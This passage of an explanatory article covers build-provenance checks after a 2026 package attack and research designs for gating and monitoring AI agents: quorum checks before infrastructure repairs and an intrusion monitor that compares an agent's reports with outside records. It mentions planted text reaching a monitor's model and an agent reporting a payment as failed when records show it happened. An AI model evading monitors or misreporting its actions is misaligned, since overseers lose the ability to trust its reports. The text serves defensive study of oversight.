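An attack in May 2026 affected 84 package files from TanStack, another popular project. SLSA (2026), which maintains a standard for build records, explains that the attacker corrupted the build process, but the records again named the expected builder, repository and workflow. SLSA suggests that independent organizations rebuild packages from the same source code on their own systems. If the results differ, something went wrong in one of the builds.

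A rebuild would provide independent evidence about the TanStack packages, because the attacker had corrupted the build and not the published source code. It would not have exposed the AsyncAPI attack, because it would have used the same malicious code. Whether two sources are independent therefore depends on which fact they are supposed to confirm.

### Acting or monitoring without full agreement

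When independent sources are scarce, a strict certifier blocks most actions. He and Yu (2026) encountered this problem in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* with agents that repair computer infrastructure. In an early trial with 40 incidents, strict checking blocked every unsafe action but also the repair in all 19 incidents that needed one.

He and Yu's solution doesn't always require the agent to know what has gone wrong. Suppose a database stops responding. If it has crashed, the agent should switch to a backup. If it is still running but cut off from part of the network, switching would leave two active databases with conflicting records. The software keeps both explanations until f + 1 independent monitoring channels have ruled one out, where f is the maximum number of channels that may be faulty. The agent may act only if the action is safe under every remaining explanation. Otherwise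 it runs a check that changes nothing, or asks a person.

An agent that finds conflicting hotel prices could similarly hold a refundable room while it looks for better evidence. This works only if a harmless action exists and the list of possible explanations includes the true one. In He and Yu's setting, operators have to write that list in advance, which is much easier for a database than for an inbox.

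Independent evidence can also help after an agent has started to act. Both workflow runs that published malicious TanStack packages were recorded as failures. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes, even though the build records looked normal.

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a monitor that makes such comparisons throughout a task. An organization specifies which events should happen and in what order, such as a human approval before a payment. The monitor looks for evidence of each event from systems the agent doesn't control. For example, the agent may report that a payment failed, while the software that sent the request and the bank that received it both have records of it. The monitor can accept the two outside records if its rules allow this, but it also reports the conflict.

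If the monitor finds no record of an approval, it checks whether the systems that should have recorded one were working. If they were, it marks the approval as unobserved, though someone may still have given it. If they weren't, it marks the approval as unknown. Grid software similarly has to distinguish a meter that reads zero from one that has stopped reporting.

An attacker can also target the monitor. If the monitor uses a language model to interpret documents, planted text can reach that model through a file the agent was allowed to create. Brömme would therefore isolate the model, prevent it from changing the monitor's rules or records, and treat its output as one more claim. The design would still provide no meaningful assurance if one attacker controlled the agent, all the sources of evidence and the rules. Brömme has not yet tested the design, so its detection and false alarm rates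 are unknown.
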